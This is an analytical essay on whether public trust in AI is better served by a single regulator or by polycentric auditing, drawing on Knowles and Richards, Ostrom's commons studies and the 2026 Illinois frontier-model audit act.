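# Many auditors or one regulator: polycentric governance and public trust in AI

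## What public trust in AI is said to require

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people, who cannot check AI systems themselves, to rely on others to keep AI safe and fair. Employers, banks, hospitals and public offices use AI in decisions about people who did not choose the system and may not know it exists. Governments and companies have published many statements of principle on how to earn public trust. The European Commission's expert group on AI, for example, listed fairness, accountability and transparency among its seven requirements for "trustworthy AI".

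If the public cannot check AI companies and their systems, someone else has to do it. An auditor is an outside body that checks a company or an AI system against stated criteria and reports the result. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules. The checking could be put under a single strong regulator or shared among several auditors and enforcers whose work overlaps. The second option draws on polycentric governance, Elinor and Vincent Ostrom's term for government by many formally independent centres of decision that take one another into account.

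The choice between these options depends on what the checkers must do before the public has reason to trust AI. Bran Knowles and John Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that public trust requires a "comprehensive and visibly functioning regulatory ecosystem". This ecosystem includes all the rules for AI, the bodies that check compliance and the bodies that punish breaches. It functions visibly when the public can see these bodies state the rules, check that companies follow them and enforce them.

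### Trust and trustworthiness

A party is trustworthy if it deserves the trust others give it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate devotes an enormous amount of attention to trust and very little to trustworthiness, although people can trust what is untrustworthy and distrust what is trustworthy. Professional investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents in Britain and Germany refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles.

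Opinion polls measure trust but not trustworthiness. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in Britain, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. O'Neill objects that such figures record an attitude to a whole profession, and that attitude may not reflect the evidence. Someone with a low opinion of bank managers may have good grounds for relying on one particular bank manager. O'Neill thinks trustworthiness is much harder to measure because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, or their schemes would fail at once.

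For O'Neill, an audit is worth having only if it helps to reveal who is trustworthy. It can do this by giving institutions an incentive to behave well, because a bad report has consequences, and by giving people without expertise some evidence for deciding whether to trust them. A system of accountability can fail at either or both. O'Neill observed that trust had fallen during two or three decades of tighter accountability in public life, and suspected that part of the cause was evidence that outsiders could not use. Hospitals gave patients consent forms they could not understand. School league tables were easy to read, but only because they treated exam grades in every subject as equivalent. O'Neill cites polls on falling trust only in general terms, and much else changed over those decades, but the observation still gives some reason to doubt that more auditing brings more trust.

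### Trusting a product and trusting an institution

Most research on trust in AI has been about products. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, adopts a typical definition, in which trust is people's willingness to accept AI, believe its suggestions and share tasks with it. This definition describes a user deciding whether to trust a tool. The review counted 53 papers on trust and the explainability or transparency of AI systems, compared with five on trust and accountability.

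In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) separate these strands by who is trusting and what they trust. A *user* knowingly works with an AI system, a *subject* lives with its effects, and a *controller* builds, buys, monitors or regulates it. Any of them may trust the technology, the organisation behind it, or the surrounding structures, meaning the laws and sanctions that are supposed to constrain both. Trust in those structures is institutional trust. Someone who drinks tap water without testing it or knowing who did has this kind of trust.

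Sociologists studied this kind of trust long before AI. Anthony Giddens (1990) argued in *The Consequences of Modernity* that people in modern societies depend on bodies of expert knowledge that they do not understand and cannot completely opt out of. In earlier societies, people could ignore the priest or the sorcerer. Today, someone who distrusts fluoride can buy bottled water, but refusing piped water altogether would be extreme. On Giddens's account, much of what looks like trust in such systems is tacit acceptance of circumstances that leave few alternatives.

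### AI as an institution

Knowles and Richards base their argument on the claim that the general public "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". A job applicant whose form goes through screening software, for example, did not choose to use it. People cannot boycott a system that they cannot see or avoid, so their distrust puts little market pressure on companies to regulate themselves better.

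Knowles and Richards next ask whether people could judge each AI system on its merits. In a standard model of trust, first developed for working relationships inside organisations, a person assesses someone's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk of relying on them, and then acts. Knowles and Richards find that the public gets stuck at every stage. Most people lack the expertise to assess an AI system, and often do not know that they have met one. The risk is hard to weigh because people must judge whether AI is good for society, rather than whether a colleague will finish a task. They also have no real choice to act on. Even a well-informed person could not keep up with the growing number of systems.

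"The Sanction of Authority: Promoting Public Trust in AI" concludes that the public can only relate to AI as a whole, which it calls "AI-as-an-institution". The term refers to the arrangement that sets rules for organisations that build or use AI, together with the resources to enforce them, and not to the technology companies. If a company puts a harmful system on the market, the institution has failed too, because it let the system through.

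Knowles and Richards therefore argue, against much of the field, that people distrust AI because they sense that nobody guarantees its trustworthiness, and that not understanding how it works contributes little to their distrust. On this view, better explanations are the wrong remedy. An explanation aimed at the public may even do damage by giving people the impression that they should check AI themselves.

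Knowles and Richards welcome companies' internal ethics boards and careful record-keeping but consider them insufficient, because they leave the public dependent on the firms' goodwill. Later events partly support this view. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, that Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society division and that OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work under commercial pressure. Because a company can dissolve such a team, having one is only weak evidence to outsiders that the company can be trusted, even if the team does good work.

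Knowles and Richards argue that the public needs "the sanction of authority", meaning expert auditors who can vouch for AI. These auditors would examine documentation of how a system was trained, what tests it went through and what uses its makers intended. Consumer, data protection and discrimination law already apply to AI, but they are hard to enforce against systems that are opaque and can discriminate through innocent-looking data. Standard documents would give auditors facts to work with. Their decisions on particular systems would build up into something like case law, which later documents and decisions could refer to.

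*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) objects to all these approaches. It argues that treating trust as a matter of audits and certificates favours the perspective of institutions and developers over that of users and communities, and undermines the way trust forms. This criticism applies less to Knowles and Richards than to most, because they want lawsuits by members of the public to shape the norms and want the system to define "trustworthy" in terms of public concerns. However, they leave the judgement of individual systems to experts.

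O'Neill would challenge them on different grounds. She insists that people without expertise need evidence they can assess, and warns against giving audits to professionals and public relations to everyone else. The two positions are compatible only if the evidence that reaches the public is about the checking: who examined the system, what they could demand to see, and what happened when they found a fault. People can often follow such evidence without knowing how a model works.

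### Signs, norms and power

Knowles and Richards borrow three "dimensions of structure" from Giddens to describe what an institution consists of. The underlying idea is that social structures shape what people do, and last only as long as people keep acting them out. Jones and Karsten (2003), in *Structuration Theory and Information Systems Research*, illustrate this with the clothes people wear to work.

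*Signification* is the set of shared signs people use to interpret a situation. A white coat in a hospital, for example, suggests a doctor. A certificate or a published fairness score might serve as such a sign for AI, provided people agree on what it stands for. Knowles and Richards see the formats for documenting AI as attempts to build a shared language in which a measured quantity can represent an abstract idea such as fairness.

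*Legitimation* is the set of norms that members of the institution must follow, upheld by sanctions. An office, for example, may have a dress code and reprimand employees who break it. Companies and governments have issued dozens of ethical principles for AI, but sanctions for violating them are scarcer. Knowles and Richards say that norms lose their legitimacy if rule-breakers go unpunished. A regulator that publicly forced a company to withdraw a biased hiring tool would strengthen the norm against such tools.

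*Domination* is used here as a neutral term for the power to get things done. A police officer in uniform can direct people who would ignore the same person in plain clothes. Giddens divides this power into control over things and command over people. For an AI auditor, the first might mean access to a company's records and models, and the second the authority to make the company change or switch off a system.

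Jones and Karsten stress that the three dimensions cannot really be separated in practice, because norms work only if someone has the power to back them, and power works through signs that people recognise. Knowles and Richards likewise hold that trust depends partly on whether the dimensions are consistent with one another. A strict rule that nobody can enforce will not reassure anyone for long, and neither will a certificate that each company interprets differently.

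### Facework

Most people deal with an institution only through its representatives, such as a judge in court, a doctor in a consulting room or the cabin crew on a plane. Giddens calls the points where they meet access points. Facework is conduct by these representatives that shows the public the institution's rules and powers at work. The sociologist Erving Goffman first used the word for how individuals maintain their own image. Giddens applied it to trust in expert systems, and Frens Kroeger (2017), in *Facework*, formally defined it after finding that scholars had been confusing the two senses.

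It is difficult to move from trusting a person to trusting the organisation or system behind them. *Trusting Organizations* (Kroeger, 2012), an earlier work on relations between firms, suggested that this happens through roles. If an observer sees a representative's good conduct as typical of the organisation and a product of its rules, the trust extends to the organisation, but it may not if the conduct looks like a personal quirk. Bad conduct affects trust in the organisation more easily. An inadequate representative can damage that trust even when everyone regards the person as untypical, because people wonder why the organisation gave them the job. If the same holds for a system of auditors, one careless auditor could reduce trust in the careful ones.

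Knowles and Richards adapt Kroeger's scheme to AI and give examples of conduct that should build trust and conduct that should erode it.

| Structure | Helpful facework | Harmful facework |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Stressing human control over AI; pointing to documentation and to outside audits of it | Grand promises about what AI will do one day; explanations of AI's workings aimed at the public |
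| Legitimation | Celebrating good AI and the removal of bad AI; displaying certificates and pointing to the rigour behind them | Hiding untrustworthy AI; a "multiplicity of self-certifications" by organisations |
| Signification | Explaining what the institution means by "trustworthy AI" and relating this to public concerns | Stressing purely technical reasons for trust; drawing attention to inconsistent interpretations of fairness |

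The representatives here include the companies that build and use AI, their employees, legislators, intergovernmental bodies and regulators.

Giddens acknowledged that facework can reassure people whether or not their trust is warranted. A cabin crew's calm good cheer probably reassures passengers as much as air safety statistics would, and it would do so even if the plane were badly maintained. Professionals also keep a "backstage" out of view. Giddens notes that patients would trust hospital staff less implicitly if they knew about every mistake made on the wards. Jones and Karsten add that a cosmetics salesperson can wear a white coat to suggest expertise they lack.

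A certificate can mislead in the same way. According to Knowles and Richards, AI certification helps only when a genuine audit lies behind it. But people who cannot assess an AI system will struggle to assess an audit of it. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger later reported that some researchers worry AI audits may promote unwarranted trust, because they reduce fairness to a few statistics and discourage a deeper look at inequality. Auditing moves part of the problem of trust from the AI to the auditor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that auditing can make the public comfortable with a suspect practice only where people already trust auditing and accept auditors as professional and independent.

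### How many checkers the argument calls for

*The Sanction of Authority* does not settle how many bodies should do the checking. Knowles and Richards refer to auditors and regulators in the plural, but also to "some authority" that makes organisations take their responsibilities seriously.

The best support for having several oversight bodies is the authors' point about power. Following Kroeger, they write that trust is stronger when the system itself supplies checks and balances on power, so that nobody has to rely on the benevolence of powerful individuals. A lone regulator that nobody oversees fits this badly, though courts or a legislature could oversee it. The later paper by Knowles, Richards and Kroeger describes researchers' growing interest in whole networks of overseers, including journalists and advocacy groups as well as regulators and auditors.

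On the other side, the table of harmful facework lists the multiplicity of self-certifications and the talk of inconsistent interpretations of fairness. A self-certification is a company's verdict on itself, so the first entry does not directly condemn a multiplicity of outside auditors, but the reason behind it may still apply to them. If five auditors apply five definitions of fairness, the public learns little from any one certificate, and a company can display whichever is most flattering. The proposed case law supports the same conclusion, since precedents can make decisions consistent only if all the decision-makers follow the same ones. The paper's objection, then, is to a lack of coordination. That objection would apply even to a single regulator if its verdicts varied from case to case, and it might not apply to several auditors who shared standards.

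### Five tests

Knowles and Richards offer no checklist, but five tests for any arrangement of checkers follow from their model.

1. Ordinary people can recognise the checkers. A white coat reassures because everyone knows what it means. An auditor that nobody has heard of may do excellent work and still send the public no signal.
2. Someone punishes breaches where the public can see it. A confidential settlement may correct a company's behaviour, but it does nothing to show that the norm is alive.
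3. The enforcers have real power. They can get hold of the evidence and can make a company change or withdraw a system. An auditor who can only write reports needs someone else to act on them.
4. The enforcers themselves face checks. These can never be complete: in a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill said that the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that people need trust precisely because every guarantee has gaps.
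5. Verdicts have a shared meaning, and it relates to what worries the public. Knowles and Richards doubt that accuracy on a test dataset, for instance, has much to do with what people fear from the systems that decide about them.

On the face of it, a single regulator should find the first and last of these requirements easier to meet, and a group of independent bodies should find the fourth easier. Punishment and power depend more on what the law provides than on the number of enforcers.

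Knowles and Richards base their central claim, that weak regulation is what makes people distrust AI, on sociological theory rather than an experiment or survey. Surveys give it some support. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a cross-national study in which trust in AI was most closely associated with confidence in AI's developers and in the adequacy of its regulation. General trust in public institutions does not automatically carry over to AI, although *Conditional Values* (2026) notes that researchers often imply that it does.

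Under O'Neill's distinction, whether having many auditors makes AI more trustworthy is a separate question from whether the public comes to trust AI as a result. Knowles and Richards expect the two to go together, since organisations that try to earn trust have to become more trustworthy in the process. But several auditors who publish their findings would also show the public more of Giddens's backstage, including faults that a single regulator might have corrected quietly. People could then come to trust AI less even as it became safer.

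## What Ostrom found about many centres of authority

The idea of polycentric governance came out of an argument about American cities. In the mid-twentieth century a metropolitan area might contain many separate municipalities, police departments and water suppliers. Many scholars thought this was chaotic and wanted a single government for each area. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that such an area was "polycentric" and might work well. They argued that only investigation could show whether a particular area was chaotic.

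They added that independent bodies form a system only to the extent that the bodies take one another into account, by competing, by making contracts and running joint projects, or by turning to a central mechanism to settle their conflicts. A dozen AI auditors who never read each other's reports would not meet this condition. The definition also allows a strong central authority, since a court or a national regulator might settle the disputes. Polycentric governance is therefore closer to a single regulator than it sounds. The difference is whether other bodies can also make rules, check compliance or punish breaches on their own authority.

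### Water and policing

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, began by studying water in California. Cities, private water companies and oil companies were pumping a coastal groundwater basin faster than it refilled, and seawater was seeping in. No single authority governed the basin. The pumpers met every month in a private association, faced one another in court, and eventually asked the legislature and the voters to approve a public district to replenish the water.

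This and other Californian studies gave the researchers three reasons to think many small authorities might do better than one large one. Small and medium-sized cities were better than large ones at monitoring performance and costs. Dissatisfied residents could move to a town whose services suited them better. A small community, unlike a neighbourhood inside a big city, could also buy services from a larger producer and change the contract if it was unhappy.

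Only the advantage in monitoring carries over easily to AI. People cannot move away from AI systems they do not know about. When communities changed contracts for water or policing, they were choosing a supplier for themselves. If an AI company hires its own auditor, the company being inspected can switch auditors, and it may prefer one who finds less.

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and colleagues studied policing, where reformers claimed that large departments would be more efficient. In Indianapolis they compared small communities that ran their own police with similar neighbourhoods that the big city department served. They asked residents to describe their experiences of crime and the police and to rate the service. The small departments generally did better. The team ran further studies in Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. None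 of these studies found a large centralised department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across multiple indicators.

The residents' ratings are the closest this research came to measuring public trust, although the political scientists William Lyons and David Lowery later disputed that people in divided metropolitan areas are better informed or more satisfied. Police officers are also much easier to judge than AI auditors, because residents see patrol cars and know whether anyone came when they called.

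A larger study covered 80 metropolitan areas and measured technical efficiency, meaning how much output an agency produces from given inputs. Elinor Ostrom and Roger Parks found that, for direct services to the public, the most efficient departments in areas with many departments produced more from the same inputs than the most efficient ones in areas with few. But areas with few producers were more efficient at supporting services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. Ostrom and Parks therefore favoured a mixture of small and large agencies.

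A similar division of labour might suit AI. Testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, so it may resemble the work of a crime laboratory. Checking how one hospital uses a diagnostic tool is more like patrol work, because it depends on local knowledge. But we can't infer from the police data that the same pattern would hold for AI. Efficiency, as the police studies measured it, is also not the main thing people want from an auditor, since a firm that completes many audits cheaply may still miss serious faults.

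### Fisheries and irrigation systems

Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and which people deplete by using them. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. Each herder gains the whole benefit of adding an animal but suffers only part of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent this "tragedy of the commons".

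Ostrom and colleagues screened more than 500 case studies by other scholars to see what users of shared resources did in practice. They found enough information to compare 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) reports that 33 of the fishing groups had rules about who could fish, and that these groups tended to solve their problems better than the 11 without them. Thirty of the 33 admitted only people who lived nearby.

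None of the fishing groups tried to cap the total catch, the measure fishery economists most often recommend. Setting a cap requires knowing how many fish there are. The groups instead restricted where, when and with what gear people could fish, and neighbours can check such rules without counting the fish. AI oversight has a comparable problem, because nobody can measure how much risk from AI a society can safely absorb. Auditors can more easily check rules about conduct, such as a duty to run certain tests before release.

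Shui Yan Tang's *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems* (1989) analysed detailed cases of irrigation systems from various parts of the world, some run by farmers and others by government agencies. Ostrom later reported that 18 of 25 farmer-run systems (72%) performed well, compared with seven of 12 government-run systems. She gave the government share as 40%, but seven of 12 is 58%.

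*The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, by Tang and Ostrom, gives a breakdown with a different base. Of 14 systems in which a government agency ran the main works, six (43%) did well on both maintenance and compliance with the rules. This does not settle which of the later numbers is wrong. If seven of 12 is correct, chance could explain the gap between farmer-run and government-run systems.

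Among the 14 systems with a government agency, those that also had a local centre of authority did better. In eight of them, farmers had a local body, under the agency, that made and enforced rules for their own stretch of canal. Six of these eight did well. In the other six systems the agency governed alone, and none did well. Tang and Ostrom explain that distant officials did not know local conditions and did not depend on the farmers for their pay. In Gondalpur, Pakistan, for example, farmers quietly replaced the official water rota with one that gave extra time to sandy or high fields.

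These are small numbers, and local bodies may form mainly where conditions already favour success. In one Thai irrigation project, farmers who got enough water from natural flooding showed little interest in an association the government had set up for them. Elsewhere in the project, where the soil was porous and farmers had no source of water besides the canal, most followed the schedules and maintained the ditches. Dependence on the canal may explain part of the apparent effect of local government.

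Research in Nepal addresses some of these doubts. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 irrigation systems, which controlled for differences in their environments. Farmer-governed systems were in better physical condition, delivered water more reliably and produced more food than government systems. The form of governance explained more of the variation than the terrain, the size of the system or the number of farmers. Many of the farmers used dams of mud, trees and stones, while aid agencies had paid for modern engineering on government systems. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002), in *Unequal Irrigators*, point out that studies of one or two villages cannot establish general relationships, so large comparisons like Lam's are especially valuable.

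Even so, most of this evidence compares local control with distant control, not many authorities with one. A village irrigation association may be the only authority on its canal, which would make it a single regulator of a very small territory. The eight systems with both an agency and a local body come closest to testing several authorities at once, but their two layers had different jobs, and the farmers' body was not meant to repeat the agency's checks.

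Punishment also mattered in the 43 irrigation systems Tang studied. Thirty-six used fines, loss of water rights or imprisonment against people who broke the rules. Ostrom reports that the other seven, which did not deliberately punish anyone, all performed poorly. AI auditing might also work poorly if there is nobody to act on the auditors' reports.

### Commons games in the laboratory

Field cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one rule, so Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker built a commons in the laboratory. Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could invest them in an outside activity with a fixed return or in a shared activity whose return depended on everyone's investment. A player with *e* tokens who put *x* of them into the shared activity earned

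w(e − x) + (x/X) · F(X),

where *w* is the fixed outside return per token, *X* is the whole group's investment in the shared activity, and *F(X)* is what that activity yields in total. The yield rises at first and then falls, as it does in an overfished sea.

A worked example shows why players overuse the resource. Let w = 5 and F(X) = 23X − 0.25X². The group does best when one more token would earn the same inside as outside, so 23 − 0.5X = 5 and X = 36. A selfish player ignores the loss that an extra token causes the others and stops only when 23 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 5. If all eight players do this, each invests 8 tokens and the total is 64. The experiment uses these two totals, 36 and 64, as benchmarks. At 64 tokens, the group receives only 39% of the best possible gain from the shared activity.

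Players who could not communicate overused the resource, roughly as the theory predicts, and with 25 tokens each they did even worse than the benchmark on average. The researchers then let them talk, gave them the power to pay a fee to fine one another, or did both. Players still made their investments privately, and nobody enforced their promises. Ostrom reports these average results for the game with 25 tokens, as percentages of the best possible gain:

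| Condition | Gain before fees and fines | Gain after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 21% | no fines |
| One discussion | 55% | no fines |
| Discussion before each round | 73% | no fines |
| Fines but no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines that the researchers imposed | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines that the players voted for | 93% | 90% |

Players gained more from talking to each other than knowledge of the best joint strategy. When another researcher, Moir, simply announced that strategy, behaviour changed for one round and then went back. Players who talked could make an agreement, watch whether most people kept it, and scold the group when the totals showed that someone had cheated.

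Players who could fine others but not discuss what to do ended up worse off than players with no fines. They punished too much, and sometimes seem to have done so out of revenge. The players were students using tokens, not companies or regulators, but the result is a reason for caution about adding AI enforcers who do not coordinate. Several bodies could penalise a company for the same fault, or for following another body's instructions, and the harm could outweigh the improvement in safety.

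In an experiment in Colombia, villagers who depended on local forests played a related game. In five villages, players could talk face to face. In five others, the researchers imposed a limit on use, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty that only the offender learned about. People took more under the imposed limit than when they could talk. Inspections were rare and punishment was secret, so this does not show that outside regulation fails in general. A regulator that inspected often and announced its penalties might have done much better, and would have come closer to the visible punishment that Knowles and Richards ask for.

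### The eight design principles

Ostrom had hoped to find particular rules that all successful commons shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She settled for more general regularities in institutions that had lasted a long time and called them design principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later refined the wording:

1. Clear boundaries separate legitimate users from everyone else, and the resource from its surroundings.
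2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users pay is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors who watch the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Punishments start very low and become harsher for repeated violations.
6. Users can settle conflicts with one another or with officials quickly, cheaply and locally.
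7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that assessed the principles. About two-thirds confirmed that lasting institutions followed most of the principles and failed ones did not. Ostrom thought that some critics had interpreted them too rigidly. She also said that "best practices" might have been a better name, because the fishers and farmers had not built their institutions with a list of principles in mind.

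This supports the principles fairly strongly as a description of durable commons, but offers less guidance on how to create one. For instance, long-lived institutions may have clear boundaries because they have had decades to settle disputes. Tang and Ostrom stress that irrigation institutions take years of trial and error, and that rapid rule changes deprive people of stable expectations. AI auditors would have to keep changing their methods as models change, so they might never get the calm period in which such institutions mature.

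### Whether police departments really overlapped

People who favour several AI auditors usually want them to overlap, so that two or more check the same company or system for the same fault and one may catch what another misses. The police studies offer little evidence for this, because departments in the 80 metropolitan areas rarely provided the same service to the same citizens. There were many departments, but each mostly had its own territory.

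The best reply is that dividing the work is itself a form of polycentric governance. A medical regulator could oversee diagnostic AI, a financial regulator could oversee credit scoring, and a specialist institute could test the underlying models. The police research gives some reason to think that this division need not be wasteful. The departments rarely duplicated one another's work, which may even be a sign that they were taking one another into account, as the 1961 definition requires.

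But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that overlap catches errors. Supporting that claim would take evidence from places where several inspectors examine the same thing. The reply also leaves room for gaps between authorities. A medical regulator and a model-testing institute might each assume that the other has checked a company. A town would quickly notice that it had no police, but a gap between AI auditors might stay hidden until something went wrong.

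### Who the users of AI safety are

The fourth principle is harder to apply to AI. It calls for monitors who are users of the resource or answer to them. In a fishery, it is obvious who the users are, but with AI that depends on what one takes the resource to be.

Suppose the resource is safety and AI companies are its users. A company that skips a test or releases a system too early uses up part of society's safety margin. It keeps the profit while others share the risk, much as Hardin's herders did. The fourth principle would then make the monitors answer to the companies, which gives the public little reassurance. The incentives also differ from those in a fishery. Fishers have good reason to watch one another because they lose their livelihood if they empty the sea, but an AI company can do harm that falls almost entirely on people outside the industry.

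AI companies understand the technology better than most outsiders do, and each has a motive to expose a rival that cuts corners. These are good reasons to let them help write technical standards and file complaints against one another, but not to let them choose or dismiss the monitors. Ostrom wrote that when one group's activities spill over onto others, outside authorities may need to help resolve the conflict or take a more active part in governing the resource.

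In Ostrom's model of how users change their rules, a user supports new rules only if the expected gain over the old ones exceeds the combined cost of negotiating them, adjusting to them, and monitoring and maintaining them in the long run. The new rules can pass once a sufficient coalition of users meets this condition, even if everyone else loses. A few large AI companies could therefore agree on expensive audits that they can easily afford in order to keep out smaller rivals, though such audits might still improve safety.

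The public could instead be the user of safety. This fits the aim of public trust much better, because the auditors would answer to the people who live with AI. However, one person's use of a safe system does not leave less safety for others. Economists call something a public good if it is hard to exclude people from its benefits and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others, and Ostrom put the peace and security of a community in that category. Since nobody's use of safety needs to be limited, the public lacks the incentive that makes fishers watch one another. There are also far too many people to meet as a village can.

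Representatives can do some of the monitoring for users. The fourth principle allows for monitors who answer to users, and many farmers' associations appoint specialised officials to enforce the rules. In Nabagram, Bangladesh, a paid distributor moved water from plot to plot so that farmers did not have to. Legislatures, courts, trade unions and consumer groups might hold AI auditors to account in a comparable way. This seems the most defensible version of the principle for AI, but it does not specify how many auditors there should be. A single regulator that answers to an elected legislature could satisfy it. Having five auditors would not be enough if they answered only to their clients.

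The third candidate for the resource is the AI industry's shared reputation. If people cannot tell AI systems apart, they may judge them all together, as Knowles and Richards argue they do. A scandal at one company would then cost every company some trust. This reputation has both features of a common-pool resource, because no company could easily exclude the others from it and misconduct would use it up.

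After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants, because each company knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies could similarly pay for inspections of one another out of self-interest, even if they didn't care much about the public.

AI developers may not all care equally about their common reputation. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that most of the field studies they reviewed found that inequality made cooperation harder. They also discuss economist Mancur Olson's idea that inequality can help a group when one member has so much at stake that it will provide a shared benefit alone, as a dominant AI company might by paying for strict inspections. In their own theoretical model, users whose stake falls below a threshold do not conserve,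 whatever the others do, and a commons with too many such users breaks down. A small developer with no brand to protect could be in that position, as could someone who releases a model anonymously. Both would also be hard to exclude, which breaks Ostrom's first principle, that a commons needs clear boundaries.

The most serious difficulty is that a company can have a good reputation without a safe product, because it can hide scandals instead of preventing them. The nuclear institute, for example, keeps its plant evaluations confidential. That may help operators to be candid with their inspectors, but the public sees little of how the rules are applied. Ostrom found that users organise more easily when reliable indicators of a resource's condition are easy to obtain. Opinion polls provide such an indicator for reputation, but AI safety has nothing as simple, so inspectors who answered to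 the industry would find it easiest to monitor the polls.

Defenders of shared reputation can reply that concealment is risky when journalists, employees and outside auditors are also looking for faults. An exposed cover-up will probably damage the industry more than the original fault would have. Independent bodies can therefore give companies that want to look safe a reason to make their systems safe. To do this they would need to be outside the industry's control, so here too the fourth principle cannot be applied as it stands.

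The shared resource could also disappear. A careful company may want an auditor to certify it separately, so that a competitor's scandal does not hurt it. If the public came to rely on such certificates, each company would have its own reputation and a stronger reason to protect it, but less reason to inspect the others.

### Recent attempts to apply the principles to AI

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies the eight principles to the resources needed to build and test AI: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the fourth principle, members of the commons must be able to audit where data came from, how a model behaves and how much computing power and energy it uses. Copying a digital file does not wear it out, but Garrido-Merchán argues, following earlier work by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom,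 that the labour of documenting, hosting and maintaining it is limited.

This suggests that the means of doing audits are a fourth, more modest resource for AI auditing. Skilled testers are scarce, and a set of secret test questions loses value once developers train their models on it. The auditors would be the users of this resource, and the principles fit quite naturally. Auditors could agree on who may use a test, who pays to replace it and what happens to anyone who leaks it. A handful of organisations that meet regularly could manage this. It would make the auditors more effective without settling whom they should answer to. Garrido-Merchán's article classifies shared AI resources and does not test whether auditors who follow the principles find more faults or earn more public trust.

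Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the principles to aligning people and semi-autonomous AI systems inside a company with the company's goals. Harré treats Ostrom's rules as changes to the payoffs in a game, where graduated sanctions can make cooperation more attractive than cheating for both people and AI systems. The mathematics makes the incentives explicit, but it models a firm's control over its own members, and the firm already has the authority that outside auditors often lack.

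### Trust among people who never meet

In Ostrom's cases, trust grew among people who knew one another or met repeatedly. Fishing groups admitted their neighbours partly because a neighbour has a local reputation to lose. Ostrom warned that opening a resource to strangers who pay for a licence could weaken trust and raise the cost of enforcement, even if the number of users fell. Players in the laboratory experiments also made their promises face to face. The public will never meet most of the people who build or audit AI.

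One can answer that the public does not have to be a party to this kind of trust. There are few enough leading AI companies, auditors and regulators for their staff to meet often, remember who broke an agreement and respond in kind. Ostrom's mechanism could work among them and make the oversight more trustworthy, but people who meet every month may also become reluctant to embarrass one another. From outside, it is difficult to tell cooperation from capture, in which a regulator or auditor serves those it is meant to check. Farmers faced less of this problem because the people who monitored the canal also had less water when someone stole it.

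The public would still need its own grounds for trust, and Ostrom's experiments offer a small clue about what those might be. Players who scolded their group for breaking an agreement did not know who had cheated. They saw only that the total was higher than agreed, which was enough to tell that the agreement had been broken. People who never meet an AI auditor might likewise judge the system from published totals, such as how many serious faults auditors found and how many of them companies corrected. The players could trust their totals because the researchers had no reason to falsify them, but someone independent would have to vouch for the totals on AI.

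## Who audits AI in 2026 and who can punish

As of December 2026, no American law requires the developer of a leading AI model to let an outside auditor check its safety work. The first such requirement takes effect in Illinois on 1 January 2028. For now, companies hire auditors because they have promised to, a few governments collect the companies' own accounts of their precautions, and public institutes and private evaluators test models by agreement. Evaluators test what a model can do or tends to do, but unlike auditors, they may have no fixed criteria to judge it against.

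Most of the new American rules concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

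Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Each year they must hire an auditor to check whether they have followed the plan and met the act's disclosure rules. The company writes the plan itself, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, and the act doesn't require the auditor to test any model. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company had fully complied with a weak plan.

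The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model would also have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. Software that rejects job applicants, the kind of system Knowles and Richards had in mind, falls well outside this definition.

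The company chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells consulting services to the company could do the audit. The act also does not stop a company from hiring a different auditor the following year.

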